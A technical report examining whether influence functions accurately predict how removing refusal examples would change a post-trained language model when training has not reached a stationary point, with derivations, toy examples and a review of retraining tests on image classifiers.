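# What influence functions say about removing safety data from models that have not converged

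## How influence functions estimate the effect of removing data

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would differ if one of its data points had counted slightly more or less. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave a formula for how far deleting one observation moves a least-squares fit, with no refitting. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. It is useful there because retraining a large network once for every example one might want to remove would take too much compute, whereas the influence estimate needs only gradients and curvature at the existing weights.

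Chat models learn to decline harmful requests partly from examples of refusals. Developers want to know whether a model would still refuse without those examples, and which ones matter most. Influence functions can estimate this without a second training run, but the estimates are based on the assumption that the first run converged.

### Training loss and stationary points

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written here as one long vector θ. Each training example zᵢ has a loss L(zᵢ, θ), a number that is small when the model does well on that example. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

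R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient ∇R(θ) is the vector of slopes of this loss, one per weight. Training moves the weights in small steps against the gradient. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the loss curves around the current weights.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which ∇R is zero. Individual examples can still have nonzero gradients there, but the total gradient from the refusal examples is equal and opposite to the total from the rest of the data. If training stops before reaching a stationary point, the gradients don't fully cancel, and the remainder is the leftover gradient, g.

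### Where refusal data enter

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, commonly in three stages, though the process varies between developers.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on prompts with written responses. The loss, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines it, is the mean cross-entropy of the answer tokens given the prompt, which is low when the model gives the written answer a high probability. Refusal data are ordinary examples here: a harmful prompt and a response that declines. In one fine-tuning set from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, the prompt asks for a program to stalk people and the response opens with "I cannot fulfill your request."
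- **Preference training** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled better. A refusal can be the better response to a harmful prompt, or the worse response to a harmless one.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own responses and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Refusal data at this stage are prompts plus a scoring rule. Nobody wrote the refusals in advance.

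The derivation below requires a loss that is a sum over fixed examples. SFT and preference training on a fixed set of pairs both meet this requirement. Reinforcement learning does not fit well, because the responses in the training data change as the weights change.

### The derivation

Koh and Liang assume that R is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. Now give one example z some extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise the altered objective:

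(1) R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss. At ε = −1/N the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which leaves the loss on the other N − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not change where the minimum is. Retraining without z therefore means finding θ(−1/N). Influence functions estimate it by taking the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0 and extrapolating linearly to ε = −1/N.

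At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so for every small ε

(2) ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Equation (2) requires the leftover gradient to be zero, since setting ε = 0 gives ∇R(θ(0)) = 0. In practice, θ(0) is taken to be the parameters where training stopped, which is valid only if g is zero there.

Differentiating (2) with respect to ε, and setting ε = 0 afterwards, gives

(3) H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0

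and solving for the rate of change gives the influence function:

(4) dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

Multiplying by −1/N turns this into an estimate of what removal does to the weights:

(5) θ(−1/N) − θ(0) ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

The gradient of the loss on z gives the direction in which the weights shift when z is removed, towards higher loss on z. The inverse Hessian then rescales this shift, making it small in directions where the loss on the whole training set rises steeply and large where that loss is nearly flat.

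The appendix of Koh and Liang reaches (4) by a slightly different route, a Taylor expansion, which makes the missing term easier to see. Away from a minimum, a single step towards the bottom of the altered loss (a Newton step) comes to roughly

Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ (g + ε ∇L(z, θ))

Dropping g gives the influence function, but it also removes the term −H⁻¹g, which is the distance the model would have moved if training had continued with nothing removed. Koh and Liang point out that this term is the same for every z, so omitting it should not change a ranking of examples. Omitting it can, however, badly distort a prediction of how much the model will change. Their argument about rankings also holds only near a minimum, because they discard a product of ε and g that depends on z.

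The straight-line extrapolation introduces error even when g is exactly zero. For least-squares regression, Cook's formula gives the true change, and (5) underestimates it by a factor of 1/(1 − v), where v lies between 0 and 1 and is large for observations with unusual inputs. In a big dataset, v is near zero for most points, so the error is negligible, but it can be large for an outlier.

Refusal data are a group of training points. To first order their effects add, so the estimate for the group replaces the single gradient in (5) with the sum of the gradients in the group. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can shift the optimum a long way, which can make the first-order estimate inaccurate.

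### From weights to refusals

A shift in several billion weights means little by itself. What people want is the effect on some behaviour, so they choose a measure f(θ) and apply the chain rule:

(6) I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z then changes f by about −I(z, f)/N.

The measure f must be differentiable in the model's weights, as *Concept Influence* (2026) states explicitly. This rules out the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which safety teams usually report, because a count of refusals changes in jumps. A common substitute is the total log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed set of refusals, one for each harmful prompt. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) instead uses a contrast between sampled aligned and misaligned completions, which enter f with opposite signs. Either way, f is only a proxy for the model's behavior. For example, a model can assign a lower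 probability to one particular refusal and still refuse with different wording.

Papers on influence functions use different sign conventions. In this report, **positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises f, and that removing it lowers f.** If f is the log-likelihood of refusals, an example with positive influence supports refusing, and the model should refuse less readily without it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, with the model's confidence in a prediction as f. Koh and Liang's formula has the same sign as (6), but their f is a test loss, so a positive value means that the example makes the prediction worse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, define ε as the weight removed, which flips the sign.

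Formula (6) also shows why the method takes little computation per example when there are many examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes computing the product of ∇f and the inverse curvature once per behaviour. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

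All of this assumes that H has an inverse and that the inverse can be interpreted as it is in the derivation. Neither assumption is safe for neural networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that loss landscapes are often singular or negatively curved, and that developers rarely train models to convergence.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the gradient's component in each direction by the curvature there. If a network has more weights than its data can determine, the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H is singular and cannot be inverted. Nearly flat directions are almost as bad, since dividing a tiny gradient by a tiny curvature can give an enormous predicted shift. Where the curvature is negative, the division is possible, but (4) then describes the movement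 of a point that is not a minimum, and the predicted shift along that direction has the wrong sign for a model that is descending the loss.

The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies the gradient component along a direction of curvature 0.001 by about 91 instead of 1,000. When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, λ must exceed the absolute value of the most negative one to make the curvature positive in every direction.

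Damping is numerically convenient, but it also changes the problem that the formula solves. Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula is the first-order answer to a problem in which the objective in (1) gains a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖² for moving away from the current weights. A large λ keeps the hypothetical model close to the existing one. When λ is much larger than the curvature in every direction that matters, the inverse is nearly I/λ, and the estimate becomes nearly proportional to a dot product of two gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their tests, where methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results.

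The Gauss-Newton matrix deals with negative curvature in another way. A network's weights determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss, so the Hessian splits into two parts. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the split for each example as

Jᵀ H_L J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂yⱼ) ∇²yⱼ

where the yⱼ are the network's outputs, J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_L is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the left-hand part, averaged over examples, and drops the other, which comes from the bending of the network itself. For any direction v, the curvature that G assigns is the average of (Jv)ᵀ H_L (Jv), and this cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs of a language model, though certainly not in its weights.

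G can still be singular, so it needs damping too, but any positive λ is enough to make G + λI invertible. However, G is not the Hessian. Martens notes that the two coincide at an optimum if the derivatives ∂L/∂yⱼ are close to zero for every training case. This condition is much stronger than stationarity, which only requires the gradients to average to zero. Text is never fully predictable, so a language model could be exactly at a stationary point without meeting Martens's condition.

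Neither repair makes the matrix smaller. For a model with seven billion weights, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so work on large models relies on further approximations. The best known is EK-FAC.

### Three meanings of removal

"The model without the safety data" can mean at least three models.

- A **rerun** goes back to the checkpoint where post-training began and repeats the same recipe without the removed examples.
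- A **warm start** takes the finished model and continues training on the examples that remain.
- A **local change** keeps the finished model as the reference and asks how it responds when the removed examples lose a little weight. The influence formula scales that response up to full removal.

When a model is trained to the minimum of a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature is at least some positive constant everywhere), the choice hardly matters. The loss on the remaining data has only one minimum, so the rerun and the warm start both reach it. The local change approximates the move to that minimum, and its only error comes from the straight-line extrapolation.

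A toy example shows how easily this fails. The model is a single weight θ, the data are the numbers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ. The minimum is at the average, 5, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. Removing the 9 lowers the average to 4. In one version of the example, training always runs to the minimum. In the other, the recipe starts at θ = 0 and stops halfway to the average, so the original model ends at 2.5, but the warm start continues all the way to the new minimum.

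| Change in θ after removing the 9 | Trained to the minimum (θ = 5) | Stopped halfway (θ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Warm start, run to the minimum | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Local change, by formula (5) | −0.8 | −1.3 |

In the left-hand column, the formula gives −0.8 instead of −1, the shortfall that Cook's factor predicts when one point in five is removed. With thousands of examples, this shortfall would be negligible. In the right-hand column, the warm start moves θ up even though the largest number has been removed, because most of the change comes from extra training. The formula gets the direction of the rerun right but overstates its size by a factor of 2.6. The loss here is exactly quadratic, so the early stop is the only problem.

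Neural networks add a second source of disagreement, since their losses are not convex and can have many minima. In the simplest case of many minima, which Bae and colleagues describe, the loss is quadratic with flat directions, and gradient descent settles at the minimum closest to its starting point. A rerun and a warm start begin at different points, so they can end at different minima even if both converge fully.

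When people ask about removing safety data, they usually have the rerun in mind, because they want to know what post-training would have produced. The formula is conceptually closest to the local change, which Bae and colleagues later formalized as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Recent papers are inconsistent about this distinction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) defines influence through weights fitted without the example, then notes in one sentence that for neural networks the estimate approximates the PBRF instead. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* studies a language model fine-tuned to misbehave and writes the formula with gradients taken at a global minimum.

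## Whether post-trained language models are near a stationary point

Post-trained language models are probably not near a stationary point, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured full gradients for image classifiers and small pretrained language models, and Hessian eigenvalues for one large chat model and one small fine-tuned classifier. Several of these networks finished training away from a stationary point, or away from a minimum. Equivalent measurements for a chat model at the end of SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning are hard to find, although the appendix of a technical report may contain one. The way developers run post-training is a stronger reason to expect a gradient to remain at the end of training than any of these measurements.

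### A flat loss curve with a large gradient

People usually stop training when the training loss flattens, and take that as convergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, checked whether the gradient has vanished by then. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet and estimated the gradient over the full training set during training. The standard recipe cuts the learning rate (the step size) tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each 30-epoch period, the loss settled but the norm (length) of the gradient stayed roughly constant.

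Smaller constant learning rates gave larger gradient norms, and a run extended to 300 epochs made no clear progress after about the fiftieth, so neither large steps nor short training explains the failure to reach a stationary point. A four-layer Transformer-XL, an early language model, behaved the same way on Wikipedia text.

The loss can stall on a slope because each step uses a small random batch of examples. For a step size η, the expected change in the loss is roughly

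−η‖∇R‖² + (η²/2) L G²

where G² is the average squared length of the batch gradients and L is the curvature along the step. The left-hand term is progress downhill, and the other is the cost of overshooting. When the two cancel, the loss stops falling, but ‖∇R‖² equals ηLG²/2, which is not zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues reach this relation, up to a constant, by an argument that they call heuristic.

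Overshooting can also happen without randomness. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves that from almost every starting point, gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a stationary point where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. Its simplest example is the loss 20θ₁² + θ₂², whose largest curvature is 40. Gradient descent reaches the minimum with a step size of 2/41 and diverges with 2/39. The losses of neural networks flatten out further from the minimum, so the weights usually bounce around instead of diverging. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size, and chat models aren't post-trained that way, but it does show that a stationary point can exist without gradient descent being able to reach it.

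Some properties of a model may hold steady even if its weights keep changing. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that functions of the learned model can converge in distribution while the weights do not. A steady refusal rate late in training is therefore no better evidence of a stationary point than a steady loss.

The gradient norm did fall to zero when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset. That network fitted its training data almost perfectly, and with cross-entropy a training loss near zero forces the gradient towards zero as long as the weights stay bounded. SFT falls between the two cases. A model with billions of weights could probably memorise a fine-tuning set if developers trained it for long enough, but they generally stop well before that.

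### Gradient norms in pretrained language models

*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tracked the gradient norm over whole training runs on four tasks. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the norm fell on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. On ImageNet, the norm rose while the loss improved. For GPT-2, which predicts the next token as chat models do, the norm hardly fell over a million steps, even though the learning rate decreased linearly and the model kept improving.

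The GPT-2 result is the closest of these to the case at hand, but the model has only 124 million parameters and had no post-training. Tran and colleagues also could not compute the gradient over the whole Pile, the model's huge training corpus, so they used a batch of 100,000 examples instead. A finite batch overstates the gradient norm on average, because sampling noise adds length to the vector. In the ImageNet experiment of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the batch grew to about 160,000 images. A batch of 100,000 cuts the noise by a factor of about 316 relative to a single example, so noise is unlikely to account for the whole result, but it could make a slowly falling norm look flat.

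The same caution applies much more strongly to the gradient norms that training software logs at every step, because they come from single batches. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) describes a 120-million-parameter language model whose logged norm more than doubled towards the end of a run on 200 billion tokens. The increase was a side effect of normalisation layers and weight decay, both of which are common, although it could be mistaken for the model moving away from a stationary point.

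A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for those weights must then be perpendicular to the weights themselves, since moving along them does nothing. By Pythagoras, every perpendicular step makes the weight vector a little longer. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls it back. The two effects balance when

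gradient norm / weight norm = √(2w/η)

where w is the strength of the weight decay. Late in training η heads towards zero, so the balance point shoots up. A hundredfold cut in the learning rate raises it tenfold, though the actual ratio lags behind because the steps have become so small. When Defazio made the weight decay shrink along with the learning rate, most of the rise disappeared and the loss ended lower.

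So we can infer little about the leftover gradient from the doubling. Defazio notes that noise and the overall scale of the normalised layers dominate the gradient norms of batches in language models. A run on 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter than that. A raw gradient norm means little by itself, because halving the weights in front of a normalisation layer doubles their gradient without changing any predictions.

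Ahn and colleagues conclude that if the training loss includes a weight-decay penalty, and some of the weights can be rescaled without affecting the output, then the loss has no stationary point unless those weights are zero. The gradient of the data loss is perpendicular to those weights and the penalty's gradient points along them, so the two can't cancel. Real normalisation layers add a tiny constant that restores some stationary points, but only where the curvature is very large.

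This result is less damaging to influence functions than it sounds, because the gradient that can't be cancelled points along the weights, and moving in that direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. Its indirect effect is a bigger problem. As the weights shrink, the curvature in the other directions grows with the inverse square of the weights' norm, until the training steps start to overshoot. The result doesn't apply to fine-tuning without weight decay.

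### Negative curvature

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, but the loss curves downwards in some directions. Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore rule out a minimum, but they don't show how large the gradient is.

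The largest model whose Hessian eigenvalues anyone has estimated seems to be OpenAI's open-weight, post-trained chat model with about 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found extremely large negative eigenvalues in this model. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the extreme eigenvalues of a matrix from its products with a few vectors, without writing out the full matrix.

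This result is hard to interpret. Granziol and Juarev computed the Hessian of the loss on 64-token stretches of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They could not use the loss that the model was trained on because OpenAI has not released its training data. A model can be at a minimum of one loss but far from any minimum of another. They also ran only ten Lanczos iterations and skipped the step that normally keeps rounding errors from building up.

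Numerical noise is a further worry. Granziol and Juarev computed each matrix-vector product by nudging the weights in opposite directions and comparing the gradients. On a model with 160 million parameters, a nudge of 10⁻⁵ gave a spectrum like that of a random matrix, and clear structure appeared only between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The run on the 120-billion-parameter model used 10⁻⁴, the bottom of that range. Random symmetric matrices have many negative eigenvalues, so noise could produce negative eigenvalues in the measured spectrum. Granziol and Juarev see no obvious artefacts in their result, but they call the plot only indicative, which seems right.

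A much smaller experiment is closer to controlled fine-tuning. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MPNet, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, here attached to a single weight matrix. They grouped training examples with similar gradients and built three training sets of 17,526 examples each. One set drew evenly from all the groups, and the other two favoured a few groups, one slightly and one heavily. They measured the curvature of the loss in 24 chosen directions. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

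| State of the model | Negative eigenvalues, out of 24 | Lowest eigenvalue | Part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops, relative to the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8 | −9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.19 |
| After the balanced mix | 0 | +0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.76 |
| After the lightly skewed mix | 3.00 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 |
| After the heavily skewed mix | 4.33 | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 |

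Refusals are usually a small share of a fine-tuning set, so real mixes probably resemble the skewed ones more than the balanced one, which would suggest that chat models often finish SFT with some negative curvature. But the study evaluated all three models on the same sample of 1,536 examples. At least two of them had trained on a different mix, so their negative eigenvalues may partly reflect the mismatch. The models are also classifiers with one adapted matrix each, rather than chat models, and finding no negative curvature in 24 directions does not rule it out in others.

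The last column is at least as relevant to influence functions. The part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops was more than half as large as the largest remaining curvature, even for the balanced mix, which had no negative eigenvalues left to remove. In this case at least, the Gauss-Newton matrix did not closely approximate the Hessian.

### Why post-training stops short

SFT often runs for only one to three epochs, with a learning rate that falls to or near zero. Developers also pick checkpoints by evaluation performance, and may deliberately stop while the training loss is still falling. The weights stop moving because the steps shrink, whether or not the gradient is near zero. Li and colleagues found that the weights were still moving during fine-tuning. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that the classical influence formula emerges from gradient training in the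 long run, but the proof requires the weights to approach a local minimum quickly enough, which a few epochs with a learning rate that shrinks toward zero do not guarantee.

A tiny final update is not evidence of a small gradient either. In plain gradient descent, the update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so a learning rate near zero makes the update tiny even when the gradient is large. With Adam-type optimizers such as AdamW, the size of the update depends even less on the size of the gradient. They divide each component of the gradient by that component's recent typical size, which Defazio notes is close to using only the signs. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate per step, whether its gradient is large or small.

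A different problem with preference training is that its loss may have no minimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, gives each pair of responses a margin m, which measures how much more the model favours the better response over the worse one than it did before DPO training. The loss on the pair is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. If the model can give every pair in the dataset a positive margin at once, it can always lower the loss by enlarging the margins, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Contradictory labels can create a minimum, because enlarging the margin on one pair then raises the loss on another.

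The gradient can become very small in this situation without making the influence formula more reliable. For example, in a model with a single weight θ and a single preference pair whose margin equals θ, the gradient shrinks as training pushes θ upwards, but so does the curvature that the formula divides by.

| θ | Size of the gradient | Curvature | Newton step | Newton step with damping of 0.01 |
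|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 0.0045 |

By θ = 10 the gradient has fallen by a factor of about 11,000, and anyone looking at the gradient norms would conclude that training had converged. But the Newton step, −H⁻¹g, which the influence formula drops, never falls below 1. Damping makes this step look negligible only because the damping penalty holds the weight in place. With cross-entropy, the gradient can also vanish while the Newton step does not whenever a network fits its data perfectly, so even the vanishing gradient on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that the undamped formula was valid there.

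The objective in reinforcement learning still has a gradient, and could in principle have a stationary point, but the training examples are not fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) holds the distribution of responses fixed and applies influence functions to the reward model, which scores the responses. This gives a well-defined answer for the reward model at one moment, but it leaves out how a different reward model would change the chat model's later responses, which become new training data.

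A small gradient can also be misleading. Many current methods compare the rewards of several responses to the same prompt and reinforce the better ones. Once the model refuses a harmful prompt every time and always earns the same reward, that prompt contributes no gradient, even if training on it did much to teach the model to refuse.

Even if SFT reached a minimum, preference training and reinforcement learning would then move the released model away from it. Suppose SFT ends at a minimum with curvature H, and the later stages move the weights by d. If the SFT loss is roughly quadratic over that distance, its gradient at the final weights is about Hd. The influence formula therefore drops a term of about −H⁻¹Hd = −d, which would undo all of the later training. Computing influence at the SFT checkpoint avoids this problem, but the estimate then describes that checkpoint rather than the model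 people use.

### Comparing the leftover gradient with the removed data

Since training almost never ends with a gradient of exactly zero, the useful question is how large the leftover gradient is compared with the gradient of the data that someone wants to remove. Call the removed examples S and their share of the training gradient

g_S = (1/N) Σ ∇L(z, θ), summed over the examples z in S

Let M be whatever curvature matrix the influence estimate uses, including its damping. For a behaviour f, the comparison is

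(7) ratio = |∇fᵀ M⁻¹ g| / |∇fᵀ M⁻¹ g_S|

The numerator is the first-order change in f from one more Newton step on the full training set. The denominator is the size of the influence estimate for removing S. A ratio of 0.05 would mean that the neglected term is small compared with the estimate. A ratio of 3 would mean that the model's remaining ordinary training is estimated to change f three times as much as removing S.

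The comparison needs the inverse curvature because raw gradient norms can be misleading. Suppose the leftover gradient has length 0.1 and lies in a steep direction with curvature 100, while the refusal data's gradient has length 0.01 and lies in a flat direction with curvature 0.1. The leftover gradient is ten times longer, but it corresponds to a movement of only 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the refusal data. If the two directions were swapped, the leftover movement would be 10,000 times larger than the refusal data's. Refusal data also tend to be a small share of the mix, which makes g_S small, so even a modest leftover gradient could outweigh it.

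The ratio in (7) takes very little computation once the influence scores are available. It is the absolute value of the sum of all the scores, divided by the absolute value of the sum of the scores in S. By formula (6), the average score over the whole training set is −∇fᵀM⁻¹g, so at a stationary point the scores of all the training examples add up to zero, for every behaviour f and every choice of M.

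In the earlier toy example, the numbers are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9. If f is the weight θ itself, each number's score is that number minus θ. At the minimum, θ = 5, each 4 has a score of −1 and the 9 has a score of 4, so the scores sum to zero. If training stops halfway, at θ = 2.5, each 4 has a score of 1.5 and the 9 has a score of 6.5, for a total of 12.5. The ratio for removing the 9 is then 12.5/6.5, or about 1.9.

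For a real model, the sum must cover the entire fine-tuning set and weight the examples as training did. Methods that rescale every gradient to the same length break the identity. The choice of M also affects the answer, and the usual approximations are crude. EK-FAC, for instance, ignores curvature that links different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested that kind of simplification on the full Hessian by multiplying it by random vectors, with and without the links between layers. Dropping the links gave an average relative error of 0.94 for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.21 for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code. For the DeepSeek model, the simplified product was on average nearly perpendicular to the true one. Gradients from real examples are not random vectors, and the Gauss-Newton matrix may behave better than the Hessian, so these figures don't translate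 directly into errors in influence scores. But they do mean that a reassuring ratio under one approximation might not hold under a better one.

None of the studies above computed this ratio, and no published value for a post-trained language model is easy to find. Some group may have computed one, since it takes little extra work after scoring a full fine-tuning set.

A large ratio would show that the stationarity assumption fails badly for that model and that removal, but the estimate could still be useful for predicting a rerun. The original run and the rerun both stop early, so they share much of the unfinished training, and that shared part drops out of the difference between them. In the toy example, the formula gets the direction of the rerun right despite a ratio of 1.9.

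## Early tests against retraining, for single examples and for groups

The most direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the data, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the estimate. Koh and Liang did this for a small image classifier and found good agreement. Later researchers repeated the test on larger networks and mostly found much weaker agreement. They disagreed over whether the estimates or the tests were flawed.

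### Single examples in image classifiers

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the best-known tests in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained a network, chose a test point, and estimated how removing each training example would change the loss on that point. Then they removed examples one at a time, continued training from the finished weights (a warm start), and compared the measured changes in loss with the estimates. One of their scores was the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of the estimated and measured changes. It is 1 when the rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

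Their smallest experiment used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. They trained for 60,000 steps, chose the test flower with the highest loss, and then removed the most influential training flowers one at a time, retraining for 7,500 steps after each removal. With weight decay, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51, the Hessian was singular and needed damping, and the predicted weight changes were far from the measured ones. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, as damping does, but it also gives the loss a minimum at finite weights even if the network can fit every example perfectly.

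Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and beyond five layers the predicted weight changes matched the measured ones poorly. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, which Basu and colleagues consider part of the explanation. Stronger weight decay improved the estimates. In one deep network, raising it from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Basu and colleagues also replaced the exact inverse Hessian with stochastic estimation, which approximates it from randomly drawn examples and is used for larger networks. This lowered the correlation only slightly, though more in deeper networks, so approximating the inverse was not the main source of error on Iris.

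They then used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For each network, they tested the image with the highest loss and an image with median loss, removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, and retrained for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with networks roughly in order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
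|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small CNN has only 2,600 weights and is the kind of network on which Koh and Liang had reported success. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each correlation was computed from one test image and 40 removals, so its sampling error is roughly 0.16 and only the large gaps mean much. With the small CNN on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It also fell sharply when the removed examples came from around the 30th percentile of influence instead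 of the top.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, the same amount of extra training as in the test. The loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other, changes that could easily obscure the effect of removing one training image. They also report a gradient norm of about 20, compared with 16 for a standard pretrained model. Those norms are averaged over batches of 128 images, so much of both figures may be sampling noise. The changes in loss are better evidence that the model had not converged.

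### A reply that questioned the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, although the largest eigenvalue still grew with both. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. Their replication was not exact, because they retrained only the last layer and removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss. Their result weakens the case that growing curvature explains the failures, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that size is irrelevant.

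Epifano and colleagues' results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with the earlier ones. Of the networks they tried, only a small fully connected one on MNIST had a significant correlation. They disagree with the earlier work about why larger networks score badly, and suspect the validation procedure.

One of their objections is to the Spearman correlation itself. They show two networks that both score about 0.85, though the estimated changes resemble the true ones in only one of them. The earlier toy example has a similar problem when training stops halfway, at θ = 2.5. The formula predicts a change of −1.3 for removing the 9 and −0.3 for removing a 4, whereas a warm start run to the minimum gives +1.5 and +2.75. The formula therefore ranks the two removals correctly despite getting both signs wrong. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which refusal examples to inspect, but not for predicting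 how far refusals would fall without them.

Epifano and colleagues also object to the warm start. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the network was leaving the minimum it had reached. Basu and colleagues had compared warm starts with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) corrects for the extra training by subtracting either the average result across removals or the result of further training on the full dataset. Extra training distorts the correlation only if it shifts the results by different amounts in different runs.

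Epifano and colleagues conclude in their reply that the low correlations don't show that influence functions are inaccurate. That is fair, but a flawed test doesn't show that influence functions are accurate either, and the reply doesn't identify where the procedure fails.

### When noise hides the effect of one example

One example's share of the average loss is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST. Two training runs on identical data will have different losses on a given test point if they start from different random weights or see the batches in a different order. This difference does not shrink in the same way as the dataset grows, so in a large dataset it can easily exceed the effect of one example.

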